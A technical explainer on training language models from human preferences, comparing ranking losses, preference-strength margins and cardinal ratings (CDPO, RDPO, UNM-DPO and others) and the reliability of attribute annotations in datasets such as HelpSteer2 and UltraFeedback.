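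The format also affects evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on its comparisons. A small language model generated 64 responses to each new instruction, and each reward model selected the response it rated highest. When people compared the selected responses with an older OpenAI model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored every answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0.

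AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both judge answers by comparison, so they may favour models trained on comparisons. The DPO results in HelpSteer2-Preference fit this pattern. Direct comparisons had a large advantage on those two benchmarks and almost none on MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers one by one. However, MT-Bench has only 160 prompts, which may be too few to detect a difference.

### Rankings of three or more responses

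An annotator who has already read a long prompt can judge several responses to it for little extra effort. To learn from the resulting ranking, a developer needs a model of how people rank. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. It supposes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each time, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For the ranking C, A, B this gives

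P(C, A, B) = e^r(C) / ( e^r(C) + e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) × e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives a loss from this model in an appendix. The term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage of the ranking, just as it does for two responses, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also shows. If s₁, …, s_K are the implicit rewards of the responses from best to worst, the loss is

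loss = − Σ_i log[ exp(s_i) / ( exp(s_i) + … + exp(s_K) ) ], for i from 1 to K − 1

With two responses this is ordinary DPO.

In the earlier question about summer and winter, C is correct and clear, A is correct but hard to read, and B is wrong. Partway through training, A and B had implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. If C has an implicit reward of 0.4, the model gives C a 43% chance of coming first and A a 62% chance of beating B to second place. The ranking C, A, B then has a probability of 0.43 × 0.62, or 0.27. The loss is 1.31, down from 1.79 at the start of training, when all six orders were equally likely.

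The developer could instead split the ranking into three pairs (C over A, C over B and A over B) and add up their DPO losses. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the implicit rewards up or down at this point in training.

| Response | Plackett–Luce | Three separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| C | +0.57 | +0.78 |
| A | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| B | −0.59 | −0.71 |

Both methods raise C, lower B, and push A up by 0.38 for beating B. They differ in how far they push A down for losing to C. Plackett–Luce splits the downward push between A and B, so A's share is 0.35, whereas in the separate pair it all falls on A and is 0.45.

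Splitting also treats the three pairs as independent judgements, even though C over B follows from the other two. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairs but only four choices. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that splitting is therefore statistically less efficient. If the Plackett–Luce model were correct, the two methods would arrive at the same rewards given unlimited data, because the model implies the Bradley–Terry formula for every pair. But people may not rank according to the model. For example, an annotator who starts by throwing out the worst response will produce rankings with different probabilities.

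### Does training on whole rankings help?

An early test of this question, in *LiPO*, had discouraging results. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a small model, labelled them with a reward model, and trained on the lists with several losses. A judge model compared the trained models' outputs with reference texts from the datasets. People also chose the best of three outputs, one from each method.

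| Loss | Summaries: win rate | Dialogue: win rate | Summaries: people's choice | Dialogue: people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

Plackett–Luce was no better than splitting the list into pairs. LiPO-λ, which performed best, is also a sum of pairwise DPO losses, but it weights some pairs more than others. A pair's weight depends on the gap between its two quality labels and on how much swapping the two responses would matter in the model's current ranking, where mistakes near the top count more. For the two example lists from *LiPO*, the label-gap part of the weight is about 50 times larger for the top and bottom responses of the first list than for those of the second.

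LiPO-λ therefore benefits from information that a ranking doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues also tried it on a dataset with only human rankings of three responses, where it beat DPO trained on all pairs by 1.6 points, or two or three of the 155 test prompts. Most of the methods, including ordinary DPO, improved when lists had more than two responses, so collecting more responses per prompt can help even if the developer then splits them into pairs.

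Work from 2026 is more favourable to whole rankings. Haldar and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt and kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbours. After the same number of training steps, Plackett–Luce DPO recovered the intended order better than pairwise DPO. This comparison tests whether a model can order given responses, which is what the ranking loss trains, rather than whether it writes better ones. The two methods may also have used different amounts of data in those steps. Haldar and colleagues' own method, f-RPO, gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in the ranking. Its two best versions beat Plackett–Luce DPO at both ordering and writing responses, in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

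Many datasets don't suit a strict ranking. If three of eight attempts at a maths problem are correct, there may be no reason to rank the correct ones against each other, but Plackett–Luce requires an order. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into tiers and contrasts each one only with responses in lower tiers. It reports better results than pairwise and listwise methods on maths and programming benchmarks. The method can also add verified solutions as top-ranked responses, so some of the gain may come from those solutions rather than from the treatment of ties.

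Recommendation systems have a similar problem. A user may have liked ten films out of thirty without saying which was best. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability of this outcome is a sum over every possible order of the ten liked films, which is more than 3.6 million terms. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace the sum with a simpler quantity. They give each film a weight w equal to the exponential of its implicit reward, and imagine drawing k films independently in proportion to these weights, where k is the number the user liked. The probability of drawing each liked film exactly once is

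k! × (w₁ / W) × … × (w_k / W)

where W is the total weight of all thirty films. This is never higher than the exact probability, so training minimises an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound is too high by at most (k − 1) log(1 + A/B), where A is the total weight of the liked films and B that of the others. It is therefore tightest when the other films are strong competitors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on three recommendation datasets. The table gives a standard measure of ranking quality, which is higher when liked items are nearer the top of the system's first five suggestions. Standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035.

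| Training method | Books | Films | Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| One liked item against many others | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| DPO on all pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

On books, nearly all of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from using every pair, and the joint loss added no more than chance could explain. On Reddit conversations, which have the most liked items per context, the joint loss added a further gain about as large as the gain from using every pair. The researchers also replaced the two groups of films with four tiers based on users' star ratings. With a smaller model, this raised the result from 0.065 to 0.073, so scores with many ties still gave the system a useful ranking.

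## Does it help to record how much better one response is?

A preference dataset records a corrected drug dose and a corrected typo as one win each. Developers can ask annotators to rate how strong each preference is, which takes longer. There are good theoretical reasons to expect these ratings to help, but in experiments the gains have been uneven and hard to separate from the effects of other changes to the training loss.

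### What binary choices leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training algorithm given only binary choices can always select the model its developer would most prefer.

For the proof, suppose training could produce either model M or model N. They behave identically except that M gives a better answer to a question about drug doses, while N writes a better birthday invitation. A developer who runs a health service prefers M, and a developer who sells greeting cards prefers N. The two developers agree on which dose answer and which invitation is better, so they would label every comparison identically. An algorithm that receives only those labels must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they like less. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

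The theorem matters only if the developer has to accept a worse answer to one prompt to get a better answer to another. Binary choices would be enough to find a model that gave the best answer to every prompt, if training could produce one. But models have limited capacity, and the KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the best model under DPO's objective multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by 148 if their rewards differ by 0.5, and by only 1.6 if they differ by 0.05. A developer who knows only which response won can't tell which prompts justify the larger change.

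To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs between prompts could explain this, but a held-out pair's loss can also rise because its label is wrong or the model generalises badly.

### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

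A defender of binary choices could reply that the Bradley–Terry model already estimates strength of preference from how often people choose each response. If 95% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D, the model's reward gap is 2.9 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. The proof leaves out this information because it assumes that every annotator is perfectly consistent.

Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people choose one response over another can reflect how obvious the difference is, rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with a mistake, and nearly everyone would choose accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two pairs the same reward gap.

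Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, express a similar point with a formula. If the noise in people's judgements has a different scale q(x) for each prompt, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ( [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] / q(x) )

The higher-reward response has an 88% probability of being chosen when the reward gap is 4 and the noise scale is 2, and also when the gap is 2 and the scale is 1. So even with unlimited choices between the two responses, a developer could learn only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale. Because most pairs have only one label, the developer can't observe how often each response is chosen.

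### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, a method economists have long used to measure preferences. Dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, whereas a score of 5 on a five-point scale needn't mean five times the quality of a score of 1. The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. The payments were hypothetical, but the researchers cite evidence that people give broadly similar answers when the money is real. They divided each annotator's figures by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale.

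Five annotators produced more than 25,000 judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. They estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one response listed common data structures and the other consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a value of 0.13 had two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". The published dataset, CardinalPrefs, also includes some judgements in which annotators valued an improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

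To train on these amounts, the researchers replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. They call the result cardinal DPO, or CDPO. If w is the amount and d is the implicit reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

loss = (d − w)²

This resembles IPO, except that IPO uses the same target for every pair. With β at 0.1, the target gap between the two log ratios is 5 for an amount of 0.5 and 20 for an amount of 2. Going past the target raises the loss. Whitfill and Slocum prove that reinforcement learning on a reward fitted in this way selects the preferred model if the amounts are accurate and cover every prompt and response. CDPO has the same solution under DPO's usual assumptions.

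The recorded amounts seem to contain a real signal. CDPO's implicit reward differences predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's, although CDPO had trained on amounts and DPO had not. The researchers also report that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic distribution and treat this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That argument is weaker, because the Bradley–Terry formula describes the noise in a single comparison, not the spread of amounts across pairs. The annotators agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared set.

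### Does training on these amounts help?

In the clearest of three experiments, training could produce only mixtures of two models that differed on just three prompts, so it adjusted a single number, the share of each model. For each prompt, annotators chose a response and named an amount. They then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16, with some ties counted as right for both.

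This difference is well beyond chance, so the sum of the amounts people state for separate prompts matches their overall preference better than a count of wins does. But no language model was trained, and the same people supplied both the amounts and the overall preferences. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

In a simulation, a reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. DPO received only a label for which response scored higher, while CDPO received the difference in scores. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO's improvement in average reward was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. These conditions were ideal for CDPO, since the score differences contained no human error and a reward model also graded the results.

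The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the human judgements.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
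| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern would be expected if CDPO gave more weight to pairs that people care about. However, random guessing would rank 50% of the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned to predict the annotators' choices to any useful degree. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but that is roughly ten extra wins on about 500 prompts, and they give no margin of error. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, which suggests that the category contained very few pairs.

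The results also vary strangely with β. At β = 0.01, DPO ranked 50.0% of held-out pairs correctly and CDPO 65.0%. At β = 0.25, both ranked 34.0% correctly, which is far worse than guessing. CDPO matched or beat DPO on overall, amount-weighted and importance-weighted accuracy at all three values of β, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent. Its size is unclear, and the experiment provides little evidence about a DPO model that has learned its preferences well.

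### Adding a margin to the DPO loss

Other methods keep DPO's logistic loss and build the strength of the preference into it. ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, subtracts a margin m that is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Ordinary DPO is the case where m is zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d) is the probability that the annotator finds the chosen response better, and σ(d − m) is the probability that they find it better by more than m. A margin changes the weight on each update from σ(−d) to σ(m − d). In the earlier summer and winter example, where the implicit reward difference had reached 0.5, a margin would change the loss and the weight as follows.

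| Margin | Loss | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.92 |

Training therefore keeps making large updates on a strong preference after its updates on a weak one have shrunk. Unlike the target in CDPO, the margin doesn't limit how wide the gap between the two responses can grow.

The developer has to choose a margin for each strength of preference. In their version of ODPO, Khorasani and colleagues use 0.75 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 2.25 for "much better", but annotators may not regard these steps as equal. Margins can also come from a reward model or from scores on other attributes. Whitfill and Slocum object that ODPO took its strengths from a reward model trained on binary choices, which can't supply information that the choices didn't contain.

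### Combining choices with ratings

Viano and colleagues derive a margin from DPO's original objective. Suppose each response has a rating s(x, y), perhaps from a judge model. They add a multiple of the rating to the reward that explains the annotator's choices, and maximise

average[ r(x, y) + (β/β₁) · s(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β₁ expresses how far the developer trusts the ratings, and a smaller value means more trust. As before, the best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, which is now exp( r(x, y)/β + s(x, y)/β₁ ). Solving for the reward gives

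r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − (β/β₁) · s(x, y) + β log Z(x)

The last term cancels as it does in DPO, which leaves the loss for ratings DPO, or RDPO:

loss = −log σ( d − (β/β₁) · [ s(x, A) − s(x, B) ] )

This is DPO with a margin proportional to the rating gap. In the summer and winter example, A scored 6 out of 10 and B scored 4. If β and β₁ are both 0.1, the margin is 2 and the weight on the pair rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

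Their other main method, ML-RDPO, treats the choice and the rating gap as two noisy measurements of the same hidden reward gap. It assumes that the rating gap is normally distributed around the true gap with variance V, and that its error is independent of the choice. The probabilities of the two observations then multiply, so their negative logarithms add:

loss = −log σ(d) + ( s(x, A) − s(x, B) − d )² / (2V)

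The first term is the DPO loss and the second is a squared error like CDPO's. A small V means the developer trusts the ratings. At V = 0.01, the value that worked best in the main experiments, the squared error pulls on the example pair with a force of 150 and the DPO term with a force of 0.38. The ratings therefore determine nearly all of the update until the implicit reward difference is very close to the rating gap.

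Both methods use only the difference between the two ratings, so a pair rated 9 and 7 has the same loss as a pair rated 3 and 1. Viano and colleagues leave distinguishing two good responses from two bad ones as an open problem.

### How ratings could reduce the data needed

The stronger a preference is, the less information a choice between two responses gives about its strength. With a reward gap of 5, an annotator picks the worse response about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 6 about once in 400. Telling these gaps apart would take hundreds of choice labels, but only a dozen or so ratings if ratings had a typical error of one point.

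Viano and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Let R be the highest possible reward, with all rewards at least zero, and let N be the number of pairs. For ML-RDPO, leaving out constants and minor terms, the shortfall is at most

√( C · min( R² · e^R, R² + V ) · log(|Π| / δ) / N )

Here |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is large when the dataset lacks the kinds of responses that a trained model might write. Learning from choices gives R² · e^R, and learning from ratings gives R² + V. If R is 5 and V is 1, these are about 3,700 and 26, so the same guarantee would need about 140 times as many pairs with choices as with ratings.

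Ratings might not save a real developer as much data as that figure suggests, because the bounds only limit how badly each method can do, and DPO may do much better than its bound. The exponential term appears in the guarantees for every known method that learns from a fixed set of choices, but the claim that no such method can avoid it is only a conjecture.

The result also assumes that ratings measure the same hidden reward as the choices, without bias and in the same units. A rating gap of 2 would have to mean an 88% chance that the higher-rated response is chosen. If a judge model overrates long answers, its errors don't average out, however many ratings the developer collects.

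RDPO's guarantee doesn't assume normally distributed errors. Its bound depends on the smaller of two quantities, DPO's own error and the average squared error of the rating gaps, so inaccurate ratings need not make the bound worse than DPO's. But this requires setting β₁ according to the relative size of those two errors, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

### Good, wrong and missing ratings

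Viano and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO came first in two, and an older method that also combines choices with ratings in the other. Methods that used only choices or only ratings did worse throughout.

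The level of trust in the ratings made a large difference. The researchers tried five values of each constant on Zephyr-7B and measured the AlpacaEval win rate, which was 15.1% for the starting model. The table shows some of the results, which have standard errors of up to 1.5 points.

| Trust in the ratings | RDPO | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested (β₁ = 1, V = 1) | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Best (β₁ = 1/10, V = 1/100) | 23.4% | 23.5% |
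| Highest tested (β₁ = 1/125, V = 1/200) | 15.2% | 19.6% |

A poor choice could therefore leave the model worse than before training. The main comparison used standard settings for DPO, so some of the advantage on Zephyr may come from this search. The researchers reused the best values on the other two models without further tuning, so those results are more convincing. But the best β₁ for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.005, a twentieth of the value for Zephyr, and the theory doesn't explain why.

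RDPO is partly protected against wrong ratings because the annotator's choice still determines the direction of every update. If the chosen response has the lower rating, the margin becomes negative and the pair only loses influence. For example, if the ratings differ by two points and β₁ is 1/10, the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.88 when the ratings are correct and 0.12 when they are swapped. With β₁ at 1/40, the swapped pair's weight is 0.0003, so it has almost no effect on training. ML-RDPO lacks this protection, since its squared error would pull the model towards the rejected response if the ratings were swapped.

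To test RDPO's robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. Performance hardly changed with β₁ at 1/10 but fell quickly at 1/40. Adding random noise to the ratings led to a similar conclusion. A developer who doubts the ratings can therefore still use them, but with less weight.

ML-RDPO handles missing ratings more easily. Its loss has separate terms for the choice and the rating, so the developer can drop the rating term for pairs without a rating. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B when only half of the pairs had ratings. This makes it practical to collect choices for a whole dataset and ratings for only part of it.

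### Separating strength from noise and length

A weak preference may mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that the prompt was too vague for anyone to be sure. Khorasani and colleagues try to separate the two with UNM-DPO, which combines a margin for strength with a noise scale for each prompt:

loss = −log σ( (d − m) / q(x) )

A larger q makes the loss change more gradually around the margin, so a pair whose difference is close to its margin has less influence. (In another version, q divides only d, which raises the difference needed to reach the margin on noisy prompts.)

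To estimate q, the researchers train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each one to compute d for the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt, keeping its predictions between 0.5 and 2. They fix these predictions before training the final model.

It is doubtful that q measures noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scale can be separated from the reward gaps only if a prompt has comparisons whose margins don't fit any single set of response scores. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3, the training data, meet this condition. They acknowledge that q may instead reflect task difficulty or mistakes by the auxiliary models.

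Longer responses also tend to have larger log ratios, because a log ratio is a sum over tokens. The length-normalised version, ULNM-DPO, divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4% for DPO.

The researchers trained several other versions from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which helps show where the improvement came from. The last column gives win rates against the DPO model on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, as determined by a reward model.

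| Method | Strength margin | Length normalisation | Learned scale | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No | 16.4% | – |
| ODPO, margin of 0.75 per level | Yes | No | No | 17.3% | 52.8% |
| Same loss, margin of 1 per level | Yes | No | No | 15.7% | 54.8% |
| UNM-DPO | Yes | No | Yes | 17.0% | 55.8% |
| ULNM-DPO with q fixed at 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 17.8% | 56.6% |
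| ULNM-DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.6% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 15.3% | 58.9% |

Strength margins alone changed DPO's AlpacaEval score little, raising it by 0.9 points or lowering it by 0.7 depending only on the size of the margin. Adding length normalisation to the margin of 1 per level raised the score by 2.1 points, and adding the learned scale as well raised it by a further 3.8. Without length normalisation, the learned scale added only 1.3. Margins did slightly better in direct comparisons with DPO, where the 95% confidence interval for the win rate with a margin of 1 per level was 51.4% to 58.2%, just above the 50% that would indicate a tie.

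Most of the 5.2-point improvement appeared when the researchers added components other than the margin. They didn't train a version with length normalisation and a reference model but no strength margin, so the table can't show whether the full method needs the margin. The full method also uses strength labels to calculate q. SimPO is the closest to that missing version, since it normalises for length and ignores strength, but it has no reference model. It beat every margin-only version on the HelpSteer3 prompts and did worse than all of them on AlpacaEval.

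ULNM-DPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so its higher scores don't come from longer answers. But the main results come from one training run per method, and the auxiliary models require extra computation. In a smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter model, UNM-DPO won 60.3% of comparisons with DPO at a margin of 1 per level and about 54% at either 0.5 or 1.5. The difference between margins could be due to chance, since the test used only 224 prompts.

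Annotators' strength labels can still be informative even though margins have only a modest effect. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's judgement of each pair and looked at cases where the others all chose the same response. The annotator who was set aside agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their preferences were weak and in all 2,065 cases when they were strong. Filtering may explain some of this agreement, since few strong disagreements would have survived if HelpSteer3 dropped outlying judgements, as HelpSteer2 did.

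### Inferring strength without asking for it

Response times may indicate how strong a preference is without annotators having to state it. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, but some people are always quick and some prompts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups, such as the judgements of a single annotator, and uses only the order of those times.

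ResponseRank applies the Plackett–Luce model to comparisons instead of responses. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, and the score of each comparison is the reward gap between its chosen and rejected responses. It then adds an artificial last item with a score of zero, which encourages every reward gap to be positive. Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, and the reward model currently gives them gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the observed order is

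e^1.7 / ( e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1 ) × e^0.5 / ( e^0.5 + 1 ) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42

If the slower choice had the larger gap, the probability would be 0.17, so training favours larger gaps for faster choices. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix in data without information about strength.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements per pair, and tested three signals of preference strength. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking them by the annotators' own labels, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking by response time performed poorly,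 perhaps because the recorded time included rating several qualities and explaining the choice.

Surprisingly, agreement worked better than asking people directly, but it requires several judgements of every pair. The baseline used the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether four judgements of one pair are more useful than one judgement of each of four pairs. In the language experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues tested only reward models. Their loss depends only on reward gaps, so a developer could substitute DPO's implicit rewards, but the benefit might not carry over.

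Language models can also estimate strength. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, had three models annotate 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, using three different prompts for each. The annotations included the size of the difference between the responses and the annotator's confidence that the preference was justified, both from 0 to 1. Instead of adding a margin, they gave each pair its own β:

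β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

Giving stronger preferences a larger β has a less obvious effect than adding a margin. At the start of training, a pair with β at 0.3 has ten times the influence of a pair with β at 0.03, but its influence fades sooner as the gap between the log ratios grows. When both gaps reach 20, the weaker preference has about fourteen times the influence of the stronger one. A margin has the opposite effect, because it makes strong preferences keep their influence for longer.

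He and colleagues compared the method with DPO using a single tuned β, on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate on two of them, which is weak evidence that estimating strength this way produces better answers. However, the method spares developers from tuning β separately for each model.

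## How are judgements on separate attributes collected, and how reliable are they?

A strength label shows how much better one response is than another, but not in what respect. To find out, developers ask annotators to judge attributes such as correctness and clarity separately. The extra work adds information only if annotators can judge each attribute consistently and don't base every score on their overall opinion of the response.

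Much of the evidence comes from five datasets. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had people rank responses to provocative prompts twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the annotator. NVIDIA hired people for its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores on five attributes, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked for one overall preference and a written reason. MultiPref has both attribute judgements and an overall verdict. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its pairs, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), and Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 annotators in total.

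| Dataset | Attributes | Form of judgement | Size | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | A ranking for each attribute, plus yes-or-no answers on 14 kinds of harm | 361,903 comparisons per attribute | About 70 people |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Scores from 1 to 5, with reasons | 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts | GPT-4 |
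| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Scores from 0 to 4 | 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts | About 1,000 people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | None separately | Overall preference with its strength and a reason | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 people |
| MultiPref | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Preference with its strength, for each attribute and overall | 10,461 comparisons | 227 people |

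### Setting up the task

A developer has to define each attribute and explain what its scores mean. HelpSteer2's guidelines do this with short descriptions and worked examples. In one example, the prompt quotes a paragraph and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it contains religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" is equally correct, but gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt asked for, so responses of the same length can get different verbosity scores on different prompts.

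Definitions partly determine how strongly attributes correlate. Cui and colleagues describe a helpful answer as both useful and correct, so a false answer should lose marks for helpfulness as well as truthfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which reuses UltraFeedback's prompts, still lists accuracy under helpfulness in its instructions to the models that write responses. Ji and colleagues instead told annotators to ignore safety and correctness when ranking helpfulness, so detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as both very helpful and very harmful. Even a narrow-sounding attribute can combine several qualities. HelpSteer2's correctness scale also covers completeness, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses marks for correctness.

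In all three human datasets with attribute judgements, the same person judges every attribute of a response. This saves reading time but can let one opinion influence all the scores. UltraFeedback has GPT-4 assess each of four attributes separately, and shows it all four responses to a prompt together to keep its scoring consistent across them. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) instead has a model compare two responses on several attributes within a single prompt.

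Developers then combine the annotators' judgements. HelpSteer2 has at least three annotators per response, and five if the first three differ by more than two points on helpfulness. The developers keep the judgements of the three annotators who agree most, and do the same for the preferences collected alongside these scores. In an example of preference ratings from Wang and colleagues, four annotators rate a pair of responses −3, −1, 2 and 3, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The closest three ratings are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the researchers discard the pair.

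This filter removes careless work but also real differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Zhou and colleagues argue that such disagreement can reflect expertise, culture or a legitimate conflict of values. MultiPref keeps each annotator's judgements separate, so users can decide how to treat them.

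Ties are a bigger problem for attributes than for overall quality, because two responses are often equally harmless or equally truthful. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) analysed part of MultiPref, which allows ties, and found that even for overall quality 27% of verdicts were ties. BeaverTails annotators were told that ties should be very rare and that, if two responses seemed equally safe, they should prefer the one with more objective evidence, a more neutral stance or less ambiguous wording. Its harmlessness ranking therefore also reflects qualities that have little to do with harm.

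Some tasks should not be judged. HelpSteer2's annotators skipped prompts that contained personal information, required coding or were mostly in another language. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators could declare both responses invalid, and a single such vote removed the pair. Without this option, DPO would train the model to prefer one useless response to another.

### Do annotators agree more on narrow questions?

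A common argument for separate attributes is that "Is this correct?" is easier to answer than "Is this good?" HelpSteer2 allows a direct test of this because it reports annotator agreement for each attribute, and its guidelines describe helpfulness as the overall quality rating. It measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

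| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (overall) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Correctness ratings were as reliable as helpfulness ratings, and ratings of the other three attributes were much less reliable. The final figures are biased towards helpfulness because the developers used helpfulness scores to decide which responses needed more annotators and which to drop. But ratings of the other three attributes were also less reliable before those steps.

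Part of the gap comes from the way kappa works:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The squared difference expected by chance is about twice the variance of the scores. Most HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence scores varied little. An average squared difference of 0.6 would give a kappa of 0.81 for helpfulness but only 0.29 for coherence. The published figures imply that two annotators typically differed by a little under one point on every attribute, so narrow questions did not much change how consistent annotators were in absolute terms. Agreement relative to the spread of scores matters more for training, though, because a model has to learn the differences between responses, and a disagreement of almost one point is larger than most differences in coherence.

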